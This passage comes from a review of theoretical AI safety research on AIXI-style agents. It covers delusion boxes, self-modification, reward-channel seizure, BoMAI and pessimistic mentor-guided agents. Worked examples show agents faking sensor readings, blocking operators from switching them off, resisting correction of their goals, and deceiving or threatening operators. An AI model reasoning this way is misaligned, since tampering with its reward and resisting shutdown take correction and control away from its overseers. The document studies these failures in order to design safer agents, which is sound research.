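No algorithm can identify which programs compute proper probability measures, so Wyeth gives an algorithm that assigns a proper measure to every program. It runs each program in stages and treats the outputs as increasingly precise estimates of the probabilities of finite sequences. These estimates become constraints on the measure as long as they are compatible with some probability measure. If a program's estimates become inconsistent or it stops producing them, only finitely many constraints remain, and a fixed rule selects a measure that satisfies them. A program that already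 computes a proper measure keeps it.

The resulting mixture gives a positive weight to every computable measure and is itself a proper measure. A program can approximate it in the limit but not from below, since a program that seems to have stopped may later add a constraint. Martin, Everitt and Hutter rule out only mixtures that a program can approximate from below, so their result is consistent with this one. Leike and Hutter had shown that a different mixture, which simply removes the programs that stop, cannot be approximated even in the limit for some reference computers. Wyeth avoids this obstacle by letting the construction determine the weights of the measures.

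Wyeth argues that his mixture loses little as a predictor, because both it and the universal distribution predict almost as well as any computable predictor in the long run, and a program can only approximate the updated predictions of either in the limit. But the universal distribution does better on some infinite sequences. Wyeth suggests that AIXI could use his mixture, which would remove finite histories from the theory, though he does not work out an interactive version.

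Such a version would still need a rule for what a stalled program predicts. Wyeth's rule gives as much probability as the constraints allow to sequences that come first in alphabetical order, so a stalled program predicts only zeros. If the percept encoded by zeros carried a reward of 0, an agent would treat a stalled program much like death. If it carried the highest reward, the agent would have a reason to seek out situations in which its programs stall.

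## Whether the agent would deceive its senses or change its goals

A robot that puts its moisture sensor in a glass of water raises its score without watering the flower bed. In 2011 Ring and Orseau explored such shortcuts in two thought experiments, one in which the agent can rewrite its percepts and one in which it can rewrite itself. An objective that prevents one of these shortcuts may not prevent the other.

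### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which sits between the inner environment and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program d to the box. If the inner environment returns the observation o, the agent sees d(o). At first, d leaves observations unchanged. The agent doesn't initially know that the box exists, but it can learn this from experience.

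The reward-seeking agent programs the box to replace every reward with 1. Let p be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r the average reward it would earn without using it. Using the box is then worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most p·r + (1 − p), because no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when

p > 1/(2 − r)

For r = 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

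The goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations alone, so it programs the box to show the observations that count as success. Suppose this takes three steps and works with probability p, while reaching the goal in the inner environment would take five steps. The score for success halves with every step, so the agent's expected score is at least p/8 with the box and at most 1/32 without it. It therefore uses the box if p exceeds 1/4. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to show itself a sequence it can always predict. Both agents stop observing the inner environment, whereas the reward-seeking agent overwrites only its reward and still sees everything else.

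The knowledge-seeking agent scores a history h by −ρ(h), so it tries to rule out as many programs as possible. Once it knows about the box, images it has written itself rule out no more programs, because every environment with a box would show them. For example, all the environments with a box might have a total weight of 1/4, while the true one has a weight of 1/1,024. Then ρ(h) cannot fall below 1/4 while the agent sees only its own images, but it can fall towards 1/1,024 if the agent observes the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, and that it may be the most suitable of the four for a world with many opportunities for self-deception.

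They offer these results as arguments, not rigorous proofs. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that the agent's attraction to noise, described earlier, may make it stare at a detuned television forever, which one could well regard as self-delusion. The later version that scores information gain avoids this.

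### Does utility on programs remove the temptation?

Mennen claims that his agent has no reason to deceive its senses. This extends to the delusion box if the utility function U, which scores the programs that generate the percepts, correctly identifies the flower bed in each program. A utility function on histories can also penalise the box, because the program d is part of the agent's action and therefore of its history. The goal-seeking agent uses the box because its score ignores actions.

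Heinisch later proved a simple version of Mennen's claim. She assumed that a single action, available only at the last step, builds the box in some environments, and that U gives 0 to those environments if the agent takes that action. The agent then takes the action only if it expects enough benefit from the action in other environments.

This removes the agent's motive to deceive itself, but the agent can still make a mistake. Suppose pulling a handle waters the bed in one program and wets only the sensor in another, and the robot gives these programs probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Carrying water by hand works 60 percent of the time in both. Pulling the handle has an expected utility of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for carrying water, so the robot pulls it. If this wets only the sensor, the robot gets the same reading as if it had watered the bed. If the two programs were equally probable, pulling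 the handle would have an expected utility of only 0.5, and the robot would carry the water. A robot whose utility counted wet readings would pull the handle in both cases.

The motive can return if U counts only what a program has computed. Suppose U is −1 if there are weeds in the garden, and a coin toss decides whether there are. As with the sealed box described earlier, half of the weight belongs to a lazy program that reads the toss only when the robot looks. If the robot looks, its expected utility is −1/2. If it covers the view with the delusion box, the lazy program never computes any weeds, and the expected utility rises to −1/4. Mennen's claim therefore holds only if U also counts what a program leaves uncomputed.

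### When the environment can change the agent

An agent that uses the delusion box can still end up worse off if the environment can alter its code. Ring and Orseau model this by storing the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast device outside the environment executes the code.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step at which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. Suppose the code can only be changed to a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. The original agent sets the box to show 1. Its reward is then 1 exactly as long as its code survives, so the same policy is best for both agents. This holds only if the agents know their environment and the box preserves information about the world. They expect similar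 behaviour under broader conditions.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents need to see the world to avoid danger, but using the box blinds them to it. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first reach a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but surviving does not by itself give it a high score.

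### The Simpleton Gambit

In their companion paper, Orseau and Ring let the environment read the agent's code but not change it. They use this setting to ask whether an agent would modify itself in a way that harms it. In the Simpleton Gambit, the agent can get an extremely high reward by turning itself into a simpleton.

LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* points out that a utility-maximising agent should accept the offer, because nothing else gives it as much utility. But if the offer is false, the agent ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it. Suppose the agent would get 0.6 per step by refusing, 1 per step from a genuine offer and 0 from a false one. It accepts if it assigns a probability above 0.6 to the offer being genuine.

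Heinisch studied a different offer, in which accepting replaces the agent's utility function with one that gives every history the maximum score. Whether this is attractive depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge the future. She compared three agents:

- The current-function agent scores the whole future by its present utility function and assumes it will go on acting accordingly.
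- The stepwise agent scores each step by the function it will have at that step.
- The final-function agent scores everything by the function it will have at the end.

Suppose a robot has ten steps left and earns 0.6 per step by watering the bed. Accepting the offer takes one step, during which the robot earns nothing by its current function.

| Agent | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
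| Current-function | 6 | 5.4 |
| Stepwise | 6 | 9 |
| Final-function | 6 | 10 |

The current-function agent refuses only because accepting uses up a step, and would be indifferent if accepting took no time. The stepwise agent accepts here, but with two steps left it would refuse, because accepting would be worth 1 and refusing 1.2. The final-function agent accepts in both cases.

Heinisch noted that the current-function agent plans for opportunities it will predictably not take, and that the final-function agent accepts such offers whenever it can. She invited readers to find flaws in the remaining option, the stepwise agent. One reply was that it will try to acquire utility functions that are easy to satisfy.

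### Foreseeing a change of goal

A participant in the discussion proposed an example in which the agent chooses A or B twice, but before its second choice, a program swaps the payoffs of AA and AB in its memory.

| Moves | Original payoff | Payoff after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | −1 |
| AB | −1 | 10 |
| BA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 1 | 1 |

An agent that ignores the coming swap starts with A because it expects to reach AA. After the swap it prefers AB and plays B, which gives it −1 by its original goals. An agent that foresees the swap knows it will play B second whatever it does first, so it starts with B and gets 1. The final-function agent also plays A and then B, but it does so deliberately and counts the result as 10.

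The discussion produced a fourth agent, which judges the future by its current utility function but predicts that its later selves will act on theirs. If Uₙ is the utility function at step n, the agent's action after a history h is

aₙ(h) = the action a that maximises E[ Uₙ(complete history) | ha, then aₙ₊₁, aₙ₊₂, … ]

One solves this backwards from the last step, since each action depends on the predicted later ones. The participant who proposed it described it as a game between agents, one for each utility function. Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent with changing discounts the same way.

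The fourth agent refuses to become a simpleton if the simpleton would do worse by its current function. It also has a reason to prevent other changes. In the two-step example, blocking the swap would get it 10 instead of 1, so it would give up to 9 to block it. Heinisch liked the proposal but thought the result was no longer really AIXI.

### Three value functions and a theorem

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) treat the problem more formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use from the next step onwards. The agent can switch to almost any policy or utility function at any time. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate this ability so that a safety result also covers agents with fewer options.

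They compare three ways to value an action. Let h′ be the history after the next percept, and γ the discount per step:

hedonistic: E[ u_new(h′) + γ · V(h′, present policy) ]

ignorant: E[ u_present(h′) + γ · V(h′, present policy) ]

realistic: E[ u_present(h′) + γ · V(h′, new policy) ]

The paper's example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface, which lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. For the hedonistic agent, making this change at every step is an optimal policy because it secures the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The ignorant agent assumes that its later moves will stay the same, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses to make the change because it foresees that it would play worse chess afterwards.

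The theorem about the realistic agent applies if its first policy maximises the realistic value. Every policy the agent later gives itself will then choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those of the first policy. The agent will not adopt a policy that would act worse after some possible percept, because that percept has a positive probability and adopting the policy would therefore lower the expected utility. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster. It may also adopt a policy that acts badly in situations that will never arise, since the theorem covers only the history that unfolds.

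Hibbard reported in 2012 that his agents would not choose to modify themselves. Everitt and colleagues explain that he proved only that one of the optimal policies leaves the agent unmodified, and that he assumed the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. His result therefore holds even for ignorant agents, which are indifferent to harmful changes. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

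Heinisch's classification largely matches this one:

| Function that scores the future | Expected later behaviour | In Heinisch's discussion | In Everitt and colleagues | Offer of a function that always gives the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Follows the present policy | Current-function agent | Ignorant | Indifferent if it is free |
| Each step's own | Follows the present plan | Stepwise agent | Hedonistic | Accepts if the gain exceeds any immediate cost |
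| Final | Follows the present plan | Final-function agent | No counterpart | Accepts |
| Present | Follows the later functions | Fourth agent | Realistic | Refuses if later behaviour would be worse |

The stepwise and hedonistic agents do not match exactly. The hedonistic agent already scores the current step by its new function, so it has no immediate loss to weigh. Everitt and colleagues also consider only changes that the agent makes itself, so their theorem does not cover the two-step example, where the swap comes from outside.

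### What the theorem leaves open

A realistic reward-seeking agent can refuse to change its utility function and still use the delusion box. For example, if the chess program's utility is its reward, the theorem guarantees that it will go on valuing reward, but it may still alter the chessboard software to receive reward without winning.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function are "modification-independent", meaning that the next percept and its score depend only on what the agent has done in the world, not on how it has modified itself. The original Simpleton Gambit violates this assumption because the environment reads the agent's code and rewards the change. A realistic agent that trusts the offer will accept it, since its current utility function counts the promised reward.

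Other agents may also respond to a utility function they can observe. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI system might change its goals to become better at cooperating, making promises or resisting blackmail. For example, a buyer might pay 3 in advance for a delivery that costs the agent 1, but only after checking that the agent's utility function would make it deliver. An agent that values only money would keep the payment without delivering, so the buyer refuses. If the agent first gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, the buyer pays, the agent delivers, and it gains 2 as measured by its original utility function.

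Even when the theorem applies, the agent may not behave as its designers want. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If its utility function changes as it learns about human values, it will have an incentive to stop learning. Dewey's value learner avoids this because its utility function stays fixed and takes its changing beliefs into account. A realistic agent may also remove any built-in exploration that lowers its expected utility, such as the occasional random actions of the model-free universal agent described earlier.

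### AIXI is not part of its world

All these results add self-modification to the model as an extra assumption. Ring and Orseau's agent runs on a device outside the environment, and Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows how each action changes it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. AIXI is incomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of it.

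Everitt and colleagues write that agents built on such a view are typically what they call "ignorant". Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.1 for pressing a button that also erases its planning software. If it assumes that it will keep choosing its actions as before, it counts the 0.1 but not the future reward it would lose without that software.

AIXI can represent some of these dangers indirectly. One of its hypotheses may be that once AIXI presses the button, the environment ignores all its later actions and moves the robot as a simpleton would. A program can compute this because a simpleton is computable. But AIXI with a different utility function is generally not computable, so none of AIXI's hypotheses can make the exact predictions that the fourth agent needs to foresee a change of goals.

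A computable agent doesn't automatically avoid the problem. The online discussion *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* considers connecting the output of AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, to its own source code. One participant expects AIXItl to quickly replace itself with a successor that almost certainly does nothing useful, because AIXItl starts without a good model of self-modification.

Reasoning about successors also raises a logical problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a modification only after finding a suitable proof. If the reasoning system is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent cannot approve even obviously good ones. The paper builds on the model that *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*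 (Orseau and Ring, 2012) uses to define a measure of intelligence for embedded agents. In this model, the environment computes the agent and can modify it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces AIXI's environments with "universes", which contain the agent as well as everything around it. A universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to its percepts:

λ(next action | h) and λ(next percept | ha)

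The agent therefore learns about itself the same way it learns about its surroundings. The paper uses reflective oracles so that the agent's hypotheses can include the agent itself. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device. The agent's hypotheses then include the true universe, so its predictions converge to the truth, including those about its own behaviour.

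In the two-step example, such an agent could learn from repeated swaps that it plays B after each one. But the convergence result concerns the history that occurs, so it gives little assurance about a change the agent has never made. After the first harmful change, it may no longer be the same agent.

The paper applies self-prediction mainly to cooperation. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma can treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, and cooperate for that reason. Self-prediction does not change the agent's objective, so an agent that maximises a reward in its percepts and can use a delusion box may correctly predict that it will use the box, and then use it.

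## Whether a safe and useful objective can be written down

A designer can easily write a coherent objective that is either safe or useful. If the agent gets 1 for each step at which it does nothing and 0 for any other step, the objective passes all five tests. The agent then does no harm, but it also does no work. If a supervisor instead rewards the agent for finished tasks, the agent does the work but may tamper with the reward. Wyeth hopes to narrow down which utility functions are reasonable for AIXI, but he does not think it is easy to write one that is both safe and useful. His paper with Hutter does not attempt it.

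### Why the agent would seize the reward channel

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, find that an agent that learns about its goal from observations can never separate the message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

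Suppose Anna inspects her garden at every step and enters a score between 0 and 1, which appears on a screen. A gardening robot's camera reads the screen, and the number it reads becomes the robot's reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the robot has seen. Under the garden hypothesis, the reward depends on what Anna thinks of the garden. Under the camera hypothesis, the reward is whatever number is in front of the camera. Both have always predicted the same rewards, so their relative probability is the same as in the prior.

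The garden and camera hypotheses predict different rewards if the robot holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by gardening, for a total of 600. If the garden hypothesis is right, trying the card for one step earns nothing and the robot goes back to gardening, for a total of 599.4. If the camera hypothesis is right, the robot leaves the card in place and collects 1,000. The test is therefore worthwhile if the camera hypothesis has a probability above 0.6/400.6, or about 0.15 percent. For an agent whose reward is part of its percepts, the camera hypothesis is true, so the test confirms it.

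Once the card is in place, the robot can lose reward only if someone interferes. Suppose Anna has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of removing the card and switching the robot off. Over 1,000 steps, the robot then expects to collect about 632 out of a possible 1,000, so it would give up as much as 368 to keep her out for good. In a popular article on The Decoder, the researchers write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

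The argument assumes that the agent considers the camera hypothesis and that its prior doesn't make the hypothesis extremely unlikely. It also assumes that the agent gives up little by running the test, that some available action would give it control of the channel, and that it could keep that control against people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, points out that a simple system with few possible actions may have no way to take control. An advanced system with internet access could have many ways to do so, and the summary compares resisting it to playing Go against the program AlphaGo.

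### What a built-in utility function changes

A utility function on histories removes the ambiguity, because the agent no longer has to work out its goal from a signal, but it does not make the agent safe. If the function adds up the numbers that the camera sees, the robot holds up the card without testing anything first. The designer can give the card a score of 0, but as with the moisture sensor, she would have to foresee every other trick too.

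If a utility function on the world correctly identifies the garden in every hypothesis, the card is worthless to the robot, but the robot can still have an incentive to keep people out. Suppose it scores 1 for every step at which the flower bed is moist, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per step that Anna switches it off and the bed dries out for good. The calculation is the same as before, so the robot would give up as much as 368 to prevent this. Whether it would harm Anna depends on whether the function also includes what happens to her, which the designer has to specify too.

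An agent that learns its utility function faces the same ambiguity, because the evidence about Anna's wishes also reaches the robot through some channel. Cohen and colleagues raise concerns about five approaches, including inverse reinforcement learning (which infers a person's goals from her behaviour), short-sighted agents and risk-averse agents.

### Is reward more than a number to maximise?

In July 2026, Wyeth announced the founding of AIXI Labs, a non-profit in London that studies AI safety using AIXI. One reader replied that the result about reward channels is unsurprising, because designers use rewards to signal the behaviour they want, whereas AIXI solves a problem in which the reward never had to work as a signal. The reader added that people know they perceive the world through their own senses but still learn what others want.

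This comparison gives a reason to doubt the premise about the prior. An agent that starts with a strong enough bias towards the garden hypothesis would not test the card. But AIXI's prior depends only on the length of programs, and a program that reads a number off a camera may well be shorter than one that models Anna's judgement. The bias needed to prevent the test also grows with the time the agent has left. With ten steps left, the robot tries the card if the camera hypothesis has a probability above 13 percent, but with a million steps left, the threshold is about 1.5 in a million.

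The reader also thinks current practice handles the problem fairly well, though not perfectly. Developers first train a model to predict a large body of data, then reward it over limited episodes through a relatively secure channel. People can judge a short episode more easily than a long one, and the earlier training may make the model's behaviour in new situations easier to predict.

### An agent that plans for one episode

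Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that gains nothing from power over the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. If the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining steps get a reward of 0.

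Suppose BoMAI receives a reward of 0.6 per step in an episode of 100 steps. If, after 40 steps, it persuades the operator to go out and seize power for it, it loses the 36 it would have received over the other 60 steps. Nothing the operator achieves outside can raise the episode's total reward, because the episode has already ended.

BoMAI must also believe this, and the ambiguity about reward appears again here. The reward could be the number the operator enters (the operator hypothesis) or the number stored in the computer (the memory hypothesis). Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that accepts the memory hypothesis might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number.

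Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior. A hypothesis may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ memory cells during an episode, and its prior weight is proportional to b^ℓ, where 0 < b < 1. The operator hypothesis can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, but the memory hypothesis has to track outside events to predict how they affect the current episode's reward, which should take more cells. With b = 1/2, 20 extra cells reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million. Experience cannot reverse this penalty as long as both hypotheses predict the same percepts.

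BoMAI also plans with only its most probable hypothesis, whereas AIXI averages over all of them. The difference matters because, as the card example shows, even a very improbable hypothesis can be worth testing if the possible gain is large enough.

Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if its reward does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. They prove that as b approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign hypotheses approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true hypothesis. As evidence, they report that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This is only weak support, because the theorem requires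 the assumption to hold for every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not benign. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) continues this work.

The theorem also covers only what happens eventually. For the time before, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

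To learn its tasks, BoMAI lets a human mentor choose the actions in some episodes. It does this more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, the probability that the mentor controls an episode falls towards zero. BoMAI provably comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to earn far more, but they have not proved this.

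High reward does not guarantee good answers, because the operator can reward only what convinces him. Cohen and colleagues consider this deception manageable. If an answer is found to be wrong, people can study the error and, in the next episode, ask BoMAI for the best argument against its new proposal. They also discuss blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens damage outside the room unless it gets a higher reward. They argue that the operator can defeat any such threat by doing nothing once he leaves the room.

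That reply works for threats but not for advice. BoMAI's proposals are of little use unless someone acts on them, and the theorem does not cover the consequences of doing so. BoMAI has no incentive either to cause or to prevent a disaster outside the room.

### An agent that assumes the worst and asks a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does not need a sealed room. At every step, the agent collects its hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.99. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, which is the lowest expected reward under any of the collected hypotheses. This worst case is taken across different hypotheses, whereas the Choquet integral deals with what a single belief leaves unspecified.

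Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can defer to a mentor, who chooses the next action. To decide whether to defer, it samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor according to their probabilities. It calculates the value of acting like this mentor in this world, and defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

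Suppose a robot can water a garden by hand, for a certain reward of 0.6 per step, or switch on a new pump. It has three hypotheses about the pump:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Reward per step from using the pump |
|---|---|---|
| The pump works | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| The pump leaks | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| The pump floods the garden | 0.02 | 0 now and forever |

Always using the pump has an average value of 0.85, so an agent that maximised expected reward would switch it on. With β = 0.99, the pessimistic robot keeps all three hypotheses, because the probabilities of the top two add up to only 0.98. Under the worst of the three, using the pump has a value of 0, so the robot prefers to water by hand.

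Suppose the robot also considers it equally likely that the mentor always uses the pump or always waters by hand, and draws the margin uniformly between 0 and 2. It asks the mentor only if it draws the hypotheses that the pump works and that the mentor uses it, and a margin below 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. This has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.0675, so the robot first asks after about 15 steps on average.

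If the mentor switches on the pump and it works, the robot sees a reward of 0.9, rules out the other two hypotheses and uses the pump from then on. If the mentor waters by hand, the robot concludes that he always does, so it never asks again and never uses the pump. By its own beliefs, it then loses 0.25 of reward per step, and if the pump works, it actually loses 0.3 per step. With β = 0.85, the robot would keep only the hypothesis that the pump works and switch the pump on immediately, accepting a 2 percent risk of a flood.

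Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as a flood. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be an environment that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, both predict the same percepts, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If μ_E is among the hypotheses the agent keeps, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses another action or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes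 E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E.

The designer does not have to describe E or even think of it, which is a great advantage over a utility function that must list every disaster. But the bound can require extreme pessimism. If w(μ_E) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, limiting the risk to 1 percent requires β to be within about 10⁻³² of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the agent starts with a better idea of the true environment. If μ then has probability 1/2 and μ_E is 2²⁰ times less probable, β only has to be within about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of 1.

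The theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that its rewards always exceed some fixed positive number, and that a program can recognise E from the history within certain limits on time and memory. The mentor may still cause E himself, so the design is safe only if he avoids E.

The theorem also applies to the card in front of the camera. If nobody has ever held one up, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably not be the first to do so. It will probably not be the first to use a pump that works either, because the theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. The agent can make new discoveries part of its work only if its mentor introduces them or if it accepts more risk.

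Both designs are idealised agents with no practical algorithm for the general case. Cohen and Hutter hope their design will inspire approximations that preserve its guarantees.

### From AIXI to trained systems

Wyeth argues in a May 2026 post, *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, that one obstacle affects every approach to AI alignment. The designer cannot write a formula that identifies the person an agent should serve. If she defines that person as whoever has access to a certain terminal, the agent may seize the terminal and become its own master. The agent therefore has to learn whom to serve and what that person wants. To learn this it must be competent, but a competent agent can interfere with attempts to correct it.

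One reader of *The hard core of alignment* objected that language models can already interpret descriptions of people that are much shorter than any formula. Wyeth agreed that this could help, but he expects reinforcement learning to shift a model's use of language towards whatever earns reward. If he is right, a description that identifies the correct person before training may not do so afterwards.

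Wyeth does not consider safe reinforcement learning hopeless. He mentions pessimism about unexplored actions as one way to limit an agent, but he thinks more should be possible, because people grow up to be kind without deferring to others all their lives.

AIXI Labs plans to develop safer variants of AIXI, inspired largely by Cohen's work, and apply the safety measures from those variants to agents based on language models. It also wants to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe. According to a job advertisement from AIXI Labs, its core team is Wyeth, Hutter and Ebtekar. Whoever fills the advertised job would help build its capacity for experiments almost from scratch, and test whether language-model agents deceive people or seek power in the ways the theory predicts.

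*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a March 2026 post by Wyeth, suggests what such a transfer might look like. Developers could imitate BoMAI's short horizon by training a system only on short-term feedback. They could imitate pessimism by detecting situations unlike those in the training data, perhaps by combining several models. Wyeth acknowledges, however, that AIXI plans with an explicit predictive model, whereas reinforcement learning trains a policy without exposing any such plan. A trained system may therefore have no separate place where a developer could insert a worst-case rule.

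AIXI Labs believes that agents trained continually on long tasks will become more like AIXI as they grow more capable, but concedes that this claim needs a more rigorous basis. The reader who defended reward as a signal finds it plausible that one can define a series of agents that approach AIXI, but sees little reason to think that popular training methods will produce one.

Another reader of the March post objected that AIXI leaves out inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers trained it for. AIXI has its objective by definition, but a trained system might pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training, and then behave differently when circumstances change.

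Wyeth replied that AIXI can show similar behaviour if it gives too much prior weight to a false hypothesis about how rewards arise. He also expects that a system trained on a wide range of tasks will learn to pursue reward quite generally, and he asks why a change of date would disrupt its goal but not its abilities. Cohen likewise doubts that inner misalignment is a likely problem for very advanced agents, and points out that researchers first described it within the AIXI framework. Neither reply rules out a system that has a different goal but still performs well in training, for example by pursuing reward only to avoid correction, a possibility Wyeth himself describes.

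One participant in the July discussion worried that working versions of AIXI would be dangerous in themselves. Wyeth's organisation answered that its work on AIXI variants is theoretical and that it would, if anything, advise against training language models to be more like AIXI. It conceded that the worry has some basis, since insights into AIXI might help others build more capable systems.

Even if trained systems come to resemble AIXI, Wyeth expects theorems about AIXI to hold for them only in the limit, at best. The difference between these systems and AIXI could be large enough to spoil any attempt to give a system exactly the right values. He therefore prefers to aim for a system that does little damage while it repeatedly asks people what they want.
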